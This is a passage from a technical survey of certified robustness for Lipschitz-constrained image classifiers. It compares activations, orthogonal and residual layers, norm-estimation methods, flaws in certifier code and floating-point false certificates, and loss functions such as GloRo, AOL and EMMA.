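MaxMin adds 9.1 points of certified accuracy to GloRo and 6.4 points to Local-Lip. Both gains are many times the sampling error of about half a point. When both networks use MaxMin, Local-Lip is only 2.3 points ahead of GloRo, so the activation mattered more than the tighter bound and the other differences between the two methods. MaxMin also raises accuracy under attack by more than 5 points for both methods. Most of Local-Lip's gain therefore comes from a network that is more robust to attack, and only a small part comes from a tighter proof.

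Singla, Singla and Feizi generalised MaxMin in their 2022 revision of SOC. Their Householder activation has a learned unit vector v for each pair of values z. The activation leaves z unchanged if v·z is positive and otherwise reflects it to z − 2(v·z)v. Both rules preserve the length of z, and they agree where v·z is zero, so the activation is continuous. MaxMin is the case v = (1/√2, −1/√2), in which the reflection swaps the two entries.

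Singla and colleagues also relaxed the last layer by rescaling each class's weight vector to length 1 and learning the angles between the vectors in training. If the layer were orthogonal, any two of these vectors would be √2 apart. With learned angles, the distance ‖w_A − w_B‖ can take any value between 0 and 2. The certificate divides each score difference by this distance, which is the tighter form from the first section.

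The two SOC-20 rows in the CIFAR-10 table do not show the effect of either change on its own, because the revision also introduced a new training loss. BRONet kept the rescaled last layer but went back to MaxMin.

### Seven layers in the same network

The best evidence on how much the layer type matters comes from Lai and colleagues, who tried seven types of convolutional layer in the network that the CIFAR-10 table calls CHORD LiResNet. They kept the training loss, the generated images, the training schedule and the network's eight dense layers the same. This report has not yet described two of the types. The Cholesky layer orthogonalises the columns of a matrix one after another. The regularised layer is the network's original one, an unconstrained convolution whose estimated norm is included in the training loss.

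| Layer | Convolutional layers | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 65.1 | 52.2 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68 | 85.4 | 76.6 | 65.7 | 53.3 |
| SLL | 12 | 83 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| Cayley | 6 | 68 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| Regularised | 12 | 83 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 54.2 |
| SOC | 12 | 83 | 86.6 | 78.2 | 67.0 | 54.1 |
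| BRO | 12 | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |

The networks differed in depth because LOT, Cayley and Cholesky need so much memory that Lai and colleagues had to cut the twelve convolutional layers to two or six. LOT's last place is therefore weak evidence that LOT is a worse layer, and a network with two convolutional layers still comes within 1.9 points of one with twelve. Cayley, with half the depth, is only 0.6 points behind BRO at 36/255. The parameter counts differ partly because of depth and partly because BRO's narrow V has fewer entries.

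Four layer types ran at full depth. Three, BRO, SOC and the regularised layer, are within 0.2 points (20 test images) of each other at 36/255, which is too close to rank them. SLL is 1.3 points behind the lowest of the three, which is probably a real difference. Given the argument about fading margins, it is surprising that the regularised layer ties with the two orthogonal ones, because nothing forces it to be orthogonal. Its residual connection may explain the tie, since adding the input to the output carries most of the signal past the weights.

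Smaller comparisons by Lai and colleagues support the same conclusion. In the widest ten-layer LipConvNet on CIFAR-100, with equal depth and no generated images, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 35.5% with SOC, 36.1% with LOT and 36.7% with BRO. On ImageNet, replacing the regularised convolutions with BRO raised certified accuracy by 0.5 points at 36/255 and 1.1 at 72/255, with the loss and the rest of the architecture unchanged. The dense layers may be more sensitive, since certified accuracy at 108/255 varied by 3.5 points in the CHORD LiResNet experiments when only those layers were exchanged.

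Choosing one good convolutional layer over another now changes certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most one percentage point, far less than switching from ReLU to MaxMin did in 2021. The choice still matters because a layer that needs less memory leaves room for a deeper or wider network.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Regularising a layer does not set its norm to a known value, so the norm has to be computed, usually by power iteration. This method starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, and estimates the norm as ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most. Until v reaches that direction, the estimate is too low, since W cannot stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, and the certified radius is therefore too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks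 (Extended Version)*, add that the method may fail to converge if the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction that W stretches most.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value. After n steps it takes the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and undoes the squaring by taking the 2ⁿ-th root. The largest singular value outgrows the others with each step, so the excess quickly disappears. For the example matrix, with power iteration starting from (1, 0), the two methods give:

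| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 1.7321 |
| 1 | 1.5811 | 1.6266 |
| 2 | 1.6172 | 1.6181 |
| Exact value | 1.6180 | 1.6180 |

Unlike Gram iteration, power iteration is unsafe to stop early. If a network divided twelve copies of this layer by 1.5811 instead of 1.6180, each would have a norm of 1.023, and the product would be 1.32. A certifier that used a product of 1 would report every radius as 32% larger than the layer bounds can prove. None of these certificates would be proven, though some might still be true because the product bound is itself too high.

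Real layers take longer to converge than this example. Huang and colleagues needed 137 iterations on average for one layer of their CIFAR-10 network, while training usually runs one to ten. The common remedy is to save the vector from one training step and continue from it in the next, which works because the weights change slowly.

Huang and colleagues also trained networks without this remedy. With two steps from a random start, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 0.5%, compared with 54.3% for two steps from a saved vector. Five random-start steps gave 46.0% and ten gave 51.6%. The network with 0.5% certified accuracy still had 69.0% accuracy under attack, so it was not especially easy to fool. Training had lowered a poor estimate of the norm without lowering the norm itself, and the accurate bound used at test time revealed the gap. If the final test had also stopped after two steps, it might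 have greatly overstated the network's certified accuracy.

### Flaws in a certifier's code

Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo, the method behind several later networks in the CIFAR-10 table. The most serious was a mistake in how the code rescales vectors during power iteration, which matters when weights are small.

Tobler and colleagues exploited this error by training an ordinary, unprotected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's predictions and its true Lipschitz bound essentially unchanged. GloRo's code computed tiny Lipschitz constants for this network and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. An attack found adversarial examples within this radius for 8,682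 of the certified images.

The second flaw made the code certify any output in which all scores are equal, at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an image that produces such an output. The third was a rounding problem that gave networks with very small weights a Lipschitz constant of zero. Exploiting any of these flaws requires manipulating the weights or the input, so they do not refute the certified accuracy that GloRo's developers reported for their own networks. But a user cannot trust a downloaded network merely because this code certifies it.

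Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code. It uses Gram iteration with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. They compared it with GloRo's code on networks that nobody had tampered with:

| Test images | Radius | Certified accuracy, verified code | Shortfall against GloRo's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 79.54 | 0.03 |
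| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 0.22 |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, the shortfall was 0.01 points. GloRo's estimates were therefore nearly right in these cases, where no one had manipulated the networks. But the networks were small, with dense layers and ReLU, and the CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of only 57.7% and took hours to compute bounds for.

### Rounding errors in the network

Tobler and colleagues' proof still assumes that the network calculates with exact real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. Rounding can make the scores of two images differ by a small fixed amount, however close the images are, so a network with rounding is not strictly Lipschitz. The slack in a conservative bound might cover these errors.

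Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that a verified certifier's guarantee can fail when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. For all three networks, he found pairs of inputs that the certifier declares safe but that the network, running in the common 32-bit format, puts into different classes. These pairs appeared only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In the 16-bit format, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009, the largest being about 6% of 36/255. At the radii that people use, he found no false certificate for any test image on the networks with ordinary training in 32 bits.

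Murray then altered the weights by adding a constant of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the addition and subtraction cancel almost perfectly, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. In floating-point arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The MNIST network still had an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the certificate was false, because Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, he found 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of all certificates. These counts are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some.

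Murray also developed a stricter test for dense networks. It requires the margin to exceed the Lipschitz term plus two allowances for rounding, one for the image itself and one for the worst image within the radius:

margin > L_AB · ε + E_image + E_ball

Here L_AB is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. The stricter test lowered certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring against a 64-bit run of the same network recovered most of the loss. His version of Gram iteration runs in 64-bit arithmetic and includes its own rounding error in the bound, so it is orders of magnitude faster than computing with exact fractions. At 16 bits, the allowances for rounding become too large for the test to be useful.

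### Which results rest on estimates or low precision

GloRo, LiResNet and CHORD LiResNet all use regularised layers, whose norms are computed by power iteration. BRONet has an orthogonal backbone but also uses a regularised first layer, because its developers found that this helps. CPL's formula also requires computing a spectral norm. The error can be tiny if power iteration runs to convergence in the final test.

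Lai and colleagues raise different doubts about two orthogonal layers, SOC and LOT. They cite earlier work which found that truncating the series in SOC can push the norm above 1. They also found that the Newton iteration in LOT did not reach an orthogonal matrix even after 50 steps, both with a common random initialisation and after some training. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value stayed well above 1, so the LOT layer was not orthogonal in those cases. However, a certificate fails only if the largest singular value exceeds 1, which cannot be determined from the ratio.

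LipNeXt, which holds the highest certified accuracy at 36/255, uses reduced precision to maintain its orthogonality constraint with less computation. Brau and colleagues warn that its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training, not just in the certificate. Murray's larger counterexamples at 16 bits make this a reasonable concern, but his networks were small, dense and built with ReLU, so his radii do not apply to LipNeXt. Neither he nor Tobler and colleagues tested any method from the CIFAR-10 table other than GloRo.

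Lai and colleagues ran a strong attack on a smaller BRONet. Certified accuracy was lower than accuracy under attack at every radius, which they took as support for their certificates. This check is weak because a few false certificates would still leave certified accuracy lower. Only comparing the certificates with the attack results image by image could reveal the false ones.

The published curves give a rough estimate of how an error in the bound would affect certified accuracy. BRONet's certified accuracy on real images falls from 70.6% at 36/255 to 57.2% at 72/255, or about 0.37 points for each 1/255. Underestimating L by 1% overstates a radius of 36/255 by 0.36/255, which adds about 0.13 points of certified accuracy. Underestimates of 0.1% in each of ten layers would compound to about 1%. An error would have to be about 20% to account for LipNeXt's lead of 2.6 points over BRONet on real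 images, but an error of less than 2% could reverse the order of BRO, SOC and the regularised layer in the comparison of seven layers.

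## Residual blocks, depth and width

A residual block outputs x + g(x), its input plus a learned change. The change usually comes from two or three layers with activations between them, and the direct path for x is called the shortcut. Shortcuts made very deep image classifiers trainable, and residual networks beat plain stacks of convolutions on clean accuracy. In early work on certified accuracy, however, residual networks did worse than plain ones. The LiResNet paper by Hu and colleagues cites the SOC and Cayley papers for this result on CIFAR-10 and reports the same in its own test. With six blocks of 256 channels, a plain network certified 64.0% of the test images at 36/255, and a conventional residual network certified 60.3%.

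### The bound for a sum

Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant of K. For two inputs x and y, the triangle inequality gives

‖x + g(x) − y − g(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ (1 + K) · ‖x − y‖

so the block's constant is at most 1 + K. This bound is cheap, but it ignores direction. The two lengths add up in full only if g(x) − g(y) points the same way as x − y. If they are perpendicular, the block stretches the distance by at most √(1 + K²), and if they point in opposite directions, the block may even shrink it. The error compounds over ten blocks:

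| K in each block | Bound, (1 + K)¹⁰ | Largest stretch if always perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 32 |

At K = 0.5, the certified radius would be about 19 times too small. Hu and colleagues argue that the perpendicular case is more realistic, because random vectors in high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. This argument is only a heuristic, since a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst pair of inputs, not a random pair. But the bound is tight over the whole network only if a single pair meets the worst case in every block.

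A loose bound also limits what the network can learn, because training penalises the bound and not the true stretch. Keeping the bound for ten blocks at 2 requires K to be at most 0.07 in each block, so each block can change the difference between two images by only 7% of its length. If the changes are perpendicular to that difference, the true stretch is 1.03. The network then loses almost half of the radius it could have certified, even though it does little more than pass its input along.

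### Steps that cannot stretch

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, designed a block whose change can never push two inputs apart. Their convex potential layer, CPL, computes

h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) · W σ(Wᵀx + b)

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm and σ is ReLU. In one dimension, with W = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The added term has K = 2, so the bound for a sum would be 3 for one block and 59,049 for ten, although the true constant is 1. The example also shows how a residual block escapes the limit on plain ReLU layers from the previous section.

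The formula is a gradient descent step on a convex function whose gradient is W σ(Wᵀx + b). Such a step does not move two points further apart unless they overshoot the minimum, and 2/‖W‖² is the longest step for which this is proven not to happen. Meunier and colleagues found the layer by treating a deep residual network as a differential equation solved in small steps. In the same framework, Cayley and SOC layers are two ways of computing a step that rotates the input.

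SLL, by Araujo and colleagues, gives each neuron its own step size:

h(x) = x − 2W T⁻¹ σ(Wᵀx + b)

T is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries T_i = Σ_j |WᵀW|_ij · q_j/q_i, where the q's are learned positive numbers. Araujo and colleagues proved that the block is 1-Lipschitz for any positive diagonal T such that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. This T and CPL's choice, ‖W‖² for every neuron, both meet the condition, so the proof covers both layers.

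Let d = x − y, and let s be the difference between the two ReLU outputs. ReLU never decreases and has a slope of at most 1, so each s_i lies between zero and the matching entry of Wᵀd. It follows that s_i² ≤ s_i(Wᵀd)_i. Expanding the squared distance between the two outputs gives

‖d − 2W T⁻¹s‖² = ‖d‖² − 4 Σ s_i(Wᵀd)_i/T_i + 4‖W T⁻¹s‖²

The condition on T bounds the last term by 4 Σ s_i²/T_i, which is no larger than the term subtracted before it, so the outputs are at most ‖d‖ apart. The proof only covers activations that act on each value separately with a slope between 0 and 1, which excludes MaxMin.

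For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) from the previous section, CPL divides both neurons' terms by 2.618. With equal q's, SLL divides them by 2 and 3, which makes the first neuron's term larger than in CPL and the second's smaller. If q₂ is 1.618 times q₁, both divisors become 2.618, as in CPL, but training can learn other ratios. SLL also avoids power iteration. For CPL, Meunier and colleagues run one iteration per training step and 100 before certifying.

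Araujo and colleagues tested SLL in the four network sizes that Meunier and colleagues had designed for CPL. The SLL figures below are the corrected ones, and the parameter counts are for SLL.

| Size | Convolutional layers | Parameters (millions) | CPL clean | CPL 36/255 | SLL clean | SLL 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 41 | 75.6 | 62.3 | 71.5 | 62.8 |
| Medium | 30 | 78 | 76.8 | 63.3 | 72.2 | 63.7 |
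| Large | 90 | 118 | 77.7 | 63.9 | 72.6 | 64.2 |
| X-Large | 120 | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 73.3 | 64.8 |

With either CPL or SLL layers, using nearly six times as many parameters raised certified accuracy by about two points. A pass through the training images took 163 seconds for the largest CPL network, compared with 22 for the smallest. For CPL, the gain in certified accuracy fell to 1.3 points when training used batches of 64 images instead of 256, with the small network reaching 62.9% and the largest 64.2%. The difference in clean accuracy between CPL and SLL can't be attributed to the layers alone, because they were trained with different losses and SLL had five times as many passes through the training images.

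SLL's original results overstated the benefit of larger networks. The code added 0.000001 to q_i in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which made T slightly too small and allowed the block to stretch distances. Correcting this lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.3% to 45.2% for the small network, but from 51.3% to 47.1% for the largest. The gain from size at that radius fell from 6.0 points to 1.9. An error this small can matter if training drives some of the q's close to zero, and the larger networks seem to have benefited more from it.

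Meunier and colleagues also trained CPL networks with between 100 and 1,000 convolutional layers, without normalisation layers or limits on the gradients. All of them trained, though the deepest needed a few passes over the training data before they began to improve. The extra depth did not improve clean accuracy.

In another test, they replaced the step 2/‖W‖² with a fixed step of 1, which removes the guarantee. Clean accuracy rose to 85.1%, but accuracy under attack at 36/255 was 61.5%, lower than the largest CPL network's certified accuracy of 64.4%.

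### A shortcut inside the convolution

LiResNet removes the looseness in a different way. Its blocks have no activation inside the learned change, so x + Conv(x) is linear. Hu and colleagues merge it into one convolution by adding 1 to the kernel's central weight wherever a channel feeds into itself. Power iteration can then estimate the norm of the merged convolution, which replaces the sum of two separate bounds. If the learned change is a rotation by 90°, for example, the sum gives a bound of 2, but the merged matrix stretches every vector by exactly √2. Over ten such blocks, the bound falls from 1,024 to 32. A MaxMin activation after each block keeps the network nonlinear.

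The merged block is an ordinary convolution, so a plain network of the same depth can compute anything a LiResNet can. The residual form does affect training, however. When the learned weights are close to zero, the block passes its input on nearly unchanged, whereas a plain convolution would pass on almost nothing. Hu and colleagues also scale the learned change in each block by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, which keeps a deep stack of blocks close to the identity early in training.

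They compared the three kinds of block at 256 channels, with the same loss and regularisation. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was:

| Test images | Blocks | Plain | Conventional residual | Linear residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | training failed | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5 | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
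| CIFAR-100 | 18 | training failed | 33.6 | 38.0 |

The plain network's bound is as tight as LiResNet's, layer by layer, so its collapse with depth must come from training. With 12 blocks, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.5%, compared with 80.4% for LiResNet. The conventional residual network trains at every depth but stays about six points behind LiResNet on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if a loose bound were limiting its accuracy. However, the experiment does not measure how loose the bound is, and the conventional block also differs in having two convolutions.

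Each conventional block has two convolutions, so the conventional network with six blocks has twelve. It scored 60.3%, slightly above the 59.2% of the plain network with twelve convolutions. Shortcuts therefore did not hurt at equal depth. The plain network scored higher in the earlier comparison because it was shallower, and adding depth without a good shortcut lowered accuracy.

Hu and colleagues also plotted certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 against depth for BCOP, SOC and Cayley networks. All three stop improving at some depth, while LiResNet rises from 37.2% with 6 blocks to 38.4% with 30. The figures for the older networks come from their own papers, so the curves also reflect different losses, widths and training schedules, and they are much weaker evidence than the comparison of the three kinds of block.

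### Returns from more blocks and more channels

Adding blocks to LiResNet raises certified accuracy, but the gains shrink and then stop. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 65.5% with 6 blocks to 66.3% with 12, 66.6% with 18, 66.8% with 24 and 66.9% with 30, and it stayed at 66.9% with 36. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the best result was 30.7% with 24 blocks, and 36 blocks gave 30.4%.

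Width helped more steadily. With 12 blocks, Hu and colleagues measured:

| Test images | 64 channels | 128 channels | 256 channels | 512 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 38.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 28.7 | 29.8 | 30.0 | 30.6 |

Each doubling of width adds between 0.6 and 1.0 points on CIFAR-10 but quadruples the number of weights in the blocks. A block with a 3 × 3 kernel and W channels has 9W² weights, so the twelve blocks grow from 0.4 million weights to 28 million across the table. Adding depth instead gives much the same result. With 36 blocks of 256 channels, or 21 million weights, LiResNet also reached 66.9% certified accuracy.

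Widening a plain stack of orthogonal layers gives similarly modest gains. When Lai and colleagues doubled the channels of a ten-layer LipConvNet from 32 to 64, certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 1.3 points with BRO layers, 0.8 with SOC and 0.6 with LOT.

### Added dense layers

In the CHORD LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues observe that LiResNet gains little beyond about a dozen blocks of 512 channels, even though the network is still too weak to overfit CIFAR-10's training images. They suspect that small slack in each layer's bound compounds with depth, so stacking more copies of the same block over-regularises the network. They therefore look for different kinds of layer to add.

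The first candidate was a spatial MLP, which combines values from all positions in the image using fixed learned weights. Adding eight of these after the last convolution raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100. Adding one after every convolution raised it by 0.3 and 0.2 points, respectively. Dense layers, which connect every input value to every output value, did far better. The next table shows the steps towards the final architecture, with generated images used in training at every step. The neck is the part of the network that turns the feature map into a single vector.

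| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 12 blocks of 512 channels | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| plus 8 dense layers | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| plus Cholesky layers in the neck | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| plus Cholesky residual layers as the 8 dense layers | 75.6 | 46.5 |

Using 16 dense layers instead of 8 added only another 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100, so Hu and colleagues kept 8. Each has 2,048 neurons, and together they hold about 34 million weights, more than the twelve convolutional blocks. (A better supply of generated images later raised the final network to 78.1% on CIFAR-10.)

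The Cholesky residual layer extends the idea of the linear shortcut to dense layers. It forms M = I + V from a free matrix V, finds the lower triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = MMᵀ, and uses W = L⁻¹M. Then WWᵀ = L⁻¹LLᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = I, so W is orthogonal. If V is initialized close to zero, W starts close to the identity, and the layer at first passes its input on almost unchanged, as a LiResNet block does.

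Hu and colleagues did not try every combination of convolution and dense layer. They left the convolutions regularised throughout, because orthogonal ones would have required Fourier transforms, and changed only the dense layers. With the final mix of training images, certified accuracy at 36/255 was:

| Dense layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AOL | 75.4 | – |
| SLL, corrected | 75.6 | 48.9 |
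| Sandwich | 76.1 | 48.3 |
| Regularised | 77.0 | 48.2 |
| Cayley | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| Matrix exponential, as in SOC | 78.1 | 49.8 |
| Cholesky | 78.1 | 50.1 |

The Sandwich layer places an activation between two matrices that share one constraint. The three orthogonal layers rank highest on both datasets. Cholesky layers were chosen over the matrix exponential because they took 32 seconds per training pass instead of 51.

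The spread on CIFAR-10 is 2.7 points, while the best convolutional layers in Lai and colleagues' comparison were nearly tied. Regularised layers do well as convolutions but fall 1.1 points behind Cholesky as dense layers. Hu and colleagues attribute this to power iteration needing more steps to give a reliable gradient for a large dense matrix than for a small kernel. Their training curves fit this explanation, since the regularised dense layers started poorly and overtook SLL and Sandwich only after roughly 300 to 600 passes.

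The added layers help less without generated images. On real images alone, CHORD LiResNet is 2.3 or 2.9 points ahead of LiResNet, depending on which group trained it. That is about half the 5.6 points in the table of steps. Part of the difference may come from the training radius, which Hu and colleagues raised from 72/255 to 108/255 for the newer network.

### Size against design

SLL X-Large has 236 million parameters and certifies 64.8% at 36/255, while CHORD LiResNet certifies 69.8% with 83 million, both from real images alone. The larger network is therefore five points worse at this radius, although it leads by 47.1% to 42.9% at 108/255. The next table shows what size bought within each design on CIFAR-10, again from real images:

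| Network | Parameters (millions) | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | about 41 to 236 | 62.3 to 64.4 | 2.1 |
| SLL | 41 to 236 | 62.8 to 64.8 | 2.0 |
| LiResNet | 5 to 49 | 64.4 to 66.9 | 2.5 |
| BRONet | 37 to 68 | 69.7 to 70.6 | 0.9 |

At the smallest radius, the 49-million-parameter LiResNet is 4.1 points ahead of the 41-million-parameter SLL network, and growing SLL almost sixfold closes only half of that gap. Design therefore mattered more than size at this radius, but the designs differ in loss, activation and training schedule as well as in the block. BRONet's gain from size also disappears on CIFAR-100, where the two sizes certify 40.1% and 40.2%.

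Certified accuracy also depends on which layers hold the parameters. Hu and colleagues attribute SLL X-Large's size to its many wide dense layers. Layers of this kind greatly improved LiResNet, but it gained almost nothing from having more than eight, and even the small SLL network has seven.

### Attention

Transformers, which have replaced convolutions in much of image recognition, also consist of residual blocks, but their main obstacle to certification is self-attention. Self-attention computes, for each part of the image, a weighted average of all the parts, with weights that themselves depend on the image. For large inputs, a small change can shift these weights abruptly, so standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant and no margin is large enough for a certificate. In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues tried transformers in which every operation has a finite constant,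 with 12 blocks of 256 channels. A version with a bounded form of attention reached a certified accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.4% on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 36/255. Replacing attention with a spatial MLP raised this to 62.6% and 33.7%, and also making the remaining residual blocks linear gave 63.3% and 36.5%. A convolutional LiResNet of the same depth and width still did better, with 66.3% and 37.8%.

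## Loss functions that enlarge the margin

A known Lipschitz constant converts a margin into a certified radius, but the training loss determines how large the margin becomes. The standard choice is cross-entropy. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_i = exp(F_i) / Σ_j exp(F_j)

and penalises −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The loss keeps falling as the correct class pulls ahead, but more and more slowly. With two classes, an extra unit of margin lowers it at a rate of 0.5 when the margin is 0, 0.27 when it is 1 and 0.00005 when it is 10.

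Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that constraining a network to be 1-Lipschitz does not limit which images it can classify correctly. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. However, rescaling shrinks the margins by the same factor as the scores. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 150 and margins of about 10, its rescaled margins are about 0.067 and its certified radii are about 0.047, a third of 36/255.

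Whether training leads to such small margins depends on τ, a factor that multiplies the scores before the softmax. With τ = 100, an image with a margin of 0.05 gets less than 1% of the maximum gradient, so its radius stays near 0.035. With the usual default, τ = 1, the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network are so small that the gradient is 0.49 at a margin of 0.05 and still 0.38 at 0.5, so images that are already safe keep influencing training. Béthune and colleagues partly blame this default for the low accuracy of published 1-Lipschitz networks. By tuning the loss, they got 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a small convolutional network, more than any network in the CIFAR-10 table trained only on real images.

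Brau and colleagues warn that training without regard to the margin gives certificates that are correct but close to zero, which describes the case of large τ. Plain cross-entropy can do much better. Lai and colleagues used it to train a ten-layer LipConvNet that certified 62.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 36/255.

### Six losses applied to the same scores

The example from the first section, a network with L = 1 that gives the correct class A a score of 0.62 and its rival B a score of 0.30, can be extended with a third class C that scores 0.10. The prediction is certified against B within a radius of 0.226, as before, and against C within 0.368. At a target radius ε of 72/255, or 0.282, it is therefore certified against C but not against B. The softmax probability of A is 0.43, which gives a plain cross-entropy loss of 0.84.

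Tsuzuku and colleagues' loss of 2018 raises every rival by the most it could gain on A within the target radius:

−log [ exp(F_y) / (exp(F_y) + Σ_{i≠y} exp(F_i + √2 L ε)) ]

The shift is 0.399, so B rises to 0.699 and C to 0.499, and the loss becomes 1.09. Since the formula includes L, the network's Lipschitz bound, training can reduce the loss by lowering L as well as by widening the margin. If the layers fix L at 1, the shift is constant.

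GloRo instead adds an artificial class, written ⊥, that stands for "not certified". If j is the predicted class, its score is

F_⊥ = max_{i≠j} (F_i + ε K_ji)

where K_ji bounds how fast the difference between the two scores can change. Here F_⊥ is 0.699, because B sets the maximum. It exceeds 0.62, so the network does not certify the image. Cross-entropy over all four scores is 1.22.

Certificate regularization, which Singla, Singla and Feizi added to SOC in 2022, leaves the scores alone and subtracts a reward for the margin M:

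−log p_y − γ · max(M, 0)

With γ = 0.5, the loss is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. The reward grows at the same rate whether the margin is 0.01 or 10, and a misclassified image receives no reward.

AOL's developers, Prach and Lampert, lowered the correct score by an offset ξ and divided all scores by a temperature T:

−T log p_y, with p = softmax((F − ξ e_y) / T)

Here e_y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and the temperature T is the inverse of Béthune and colleagues' τ. With T = 1 and ξ = √2 L ε, this is the 2018 loss, because lowering the correct class's score has the same effect as raising all the others by the same amount. For two classes, the loss equals T log(1 + exp((ξ − M)/T)). As T approaches zero, this becomes the hinge loss, max(0, ξ − M), which is zero once the margin reaches ξ. A higher T makes the loss fall toward zero more gradually. With T = 0.75 and ξ = 2, the values that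 Lai and colleagues later adopted, the example has a loss of 2.15.

EMMA, from Hu and colleagues' LiResNet paper of 2023, also shifts every rival, but the shift adapts to the image. For each rival i, it computes the radius κ_i that the network can already certify against that class and limits it to the range from 0 to ε:

κ_i = (F_y − F_i) / K_yi

−log [ exp(F_y) / Σ_i exp(F_i + ε̃_i K_yi) ], with ε̃_i = κ_i clipped to [0, ε]

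The correct class has a shift of zero. B's shift is 0.32, which raises its score to equal A's, while C gets the full 0.399. The resulting loss is 1.06. If a rival scores higher than the correct class, its shift is zero and it enters the loss as in plain cross-entropy, so training works first on getting the class right and then on increasing the radius. The optimizer has to treat ε̃_i as a constant, because otherwise B's shifted score would equal A's score and B's own score would drop out of the calculation.

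Logit annealing, which Lai and colleagues introduced with BRONet in 2025, multiplies the AOL loss by a factor that shrinks as p_y grows:

−T (1 − p_y)^β log p_y

Their default is β = 5. In the example, p_y is 0.057, the factor is 0.75 and the loss is 1.60.

These loss values are on different scales, so the gradients are more informative. The next table shows how fast each loss falls as A's score rises or as a rival's score falls.

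| Loss | Value | Pull on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Shifted cross-entropy (2018) | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GloRo | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Certificate regularization | 0.68 | 1.07 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| AOL | 2.15 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| EMMA | 1.06 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Logit annealing | 1.60 | 1.31 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

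GloRo's loss and certificate regularization push B about three times as hard as C. EMMA pushes them almost equally.

### EMMA and the changing closest rival

Hu and colleagues designed EMMA because concentrating on the closest rival can be inefficient when there are many classes. Lowering one class's score may only make another class the closest rival, and the next epoch (one pass through the training images) may undo the previous one's progress. In the first 100 epochs of training a LiResNet with a GloRo loss, they found that the closest rival changed between consecutive epochs for more than 30% of the images in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but for only about 10% in CIFAR-10.

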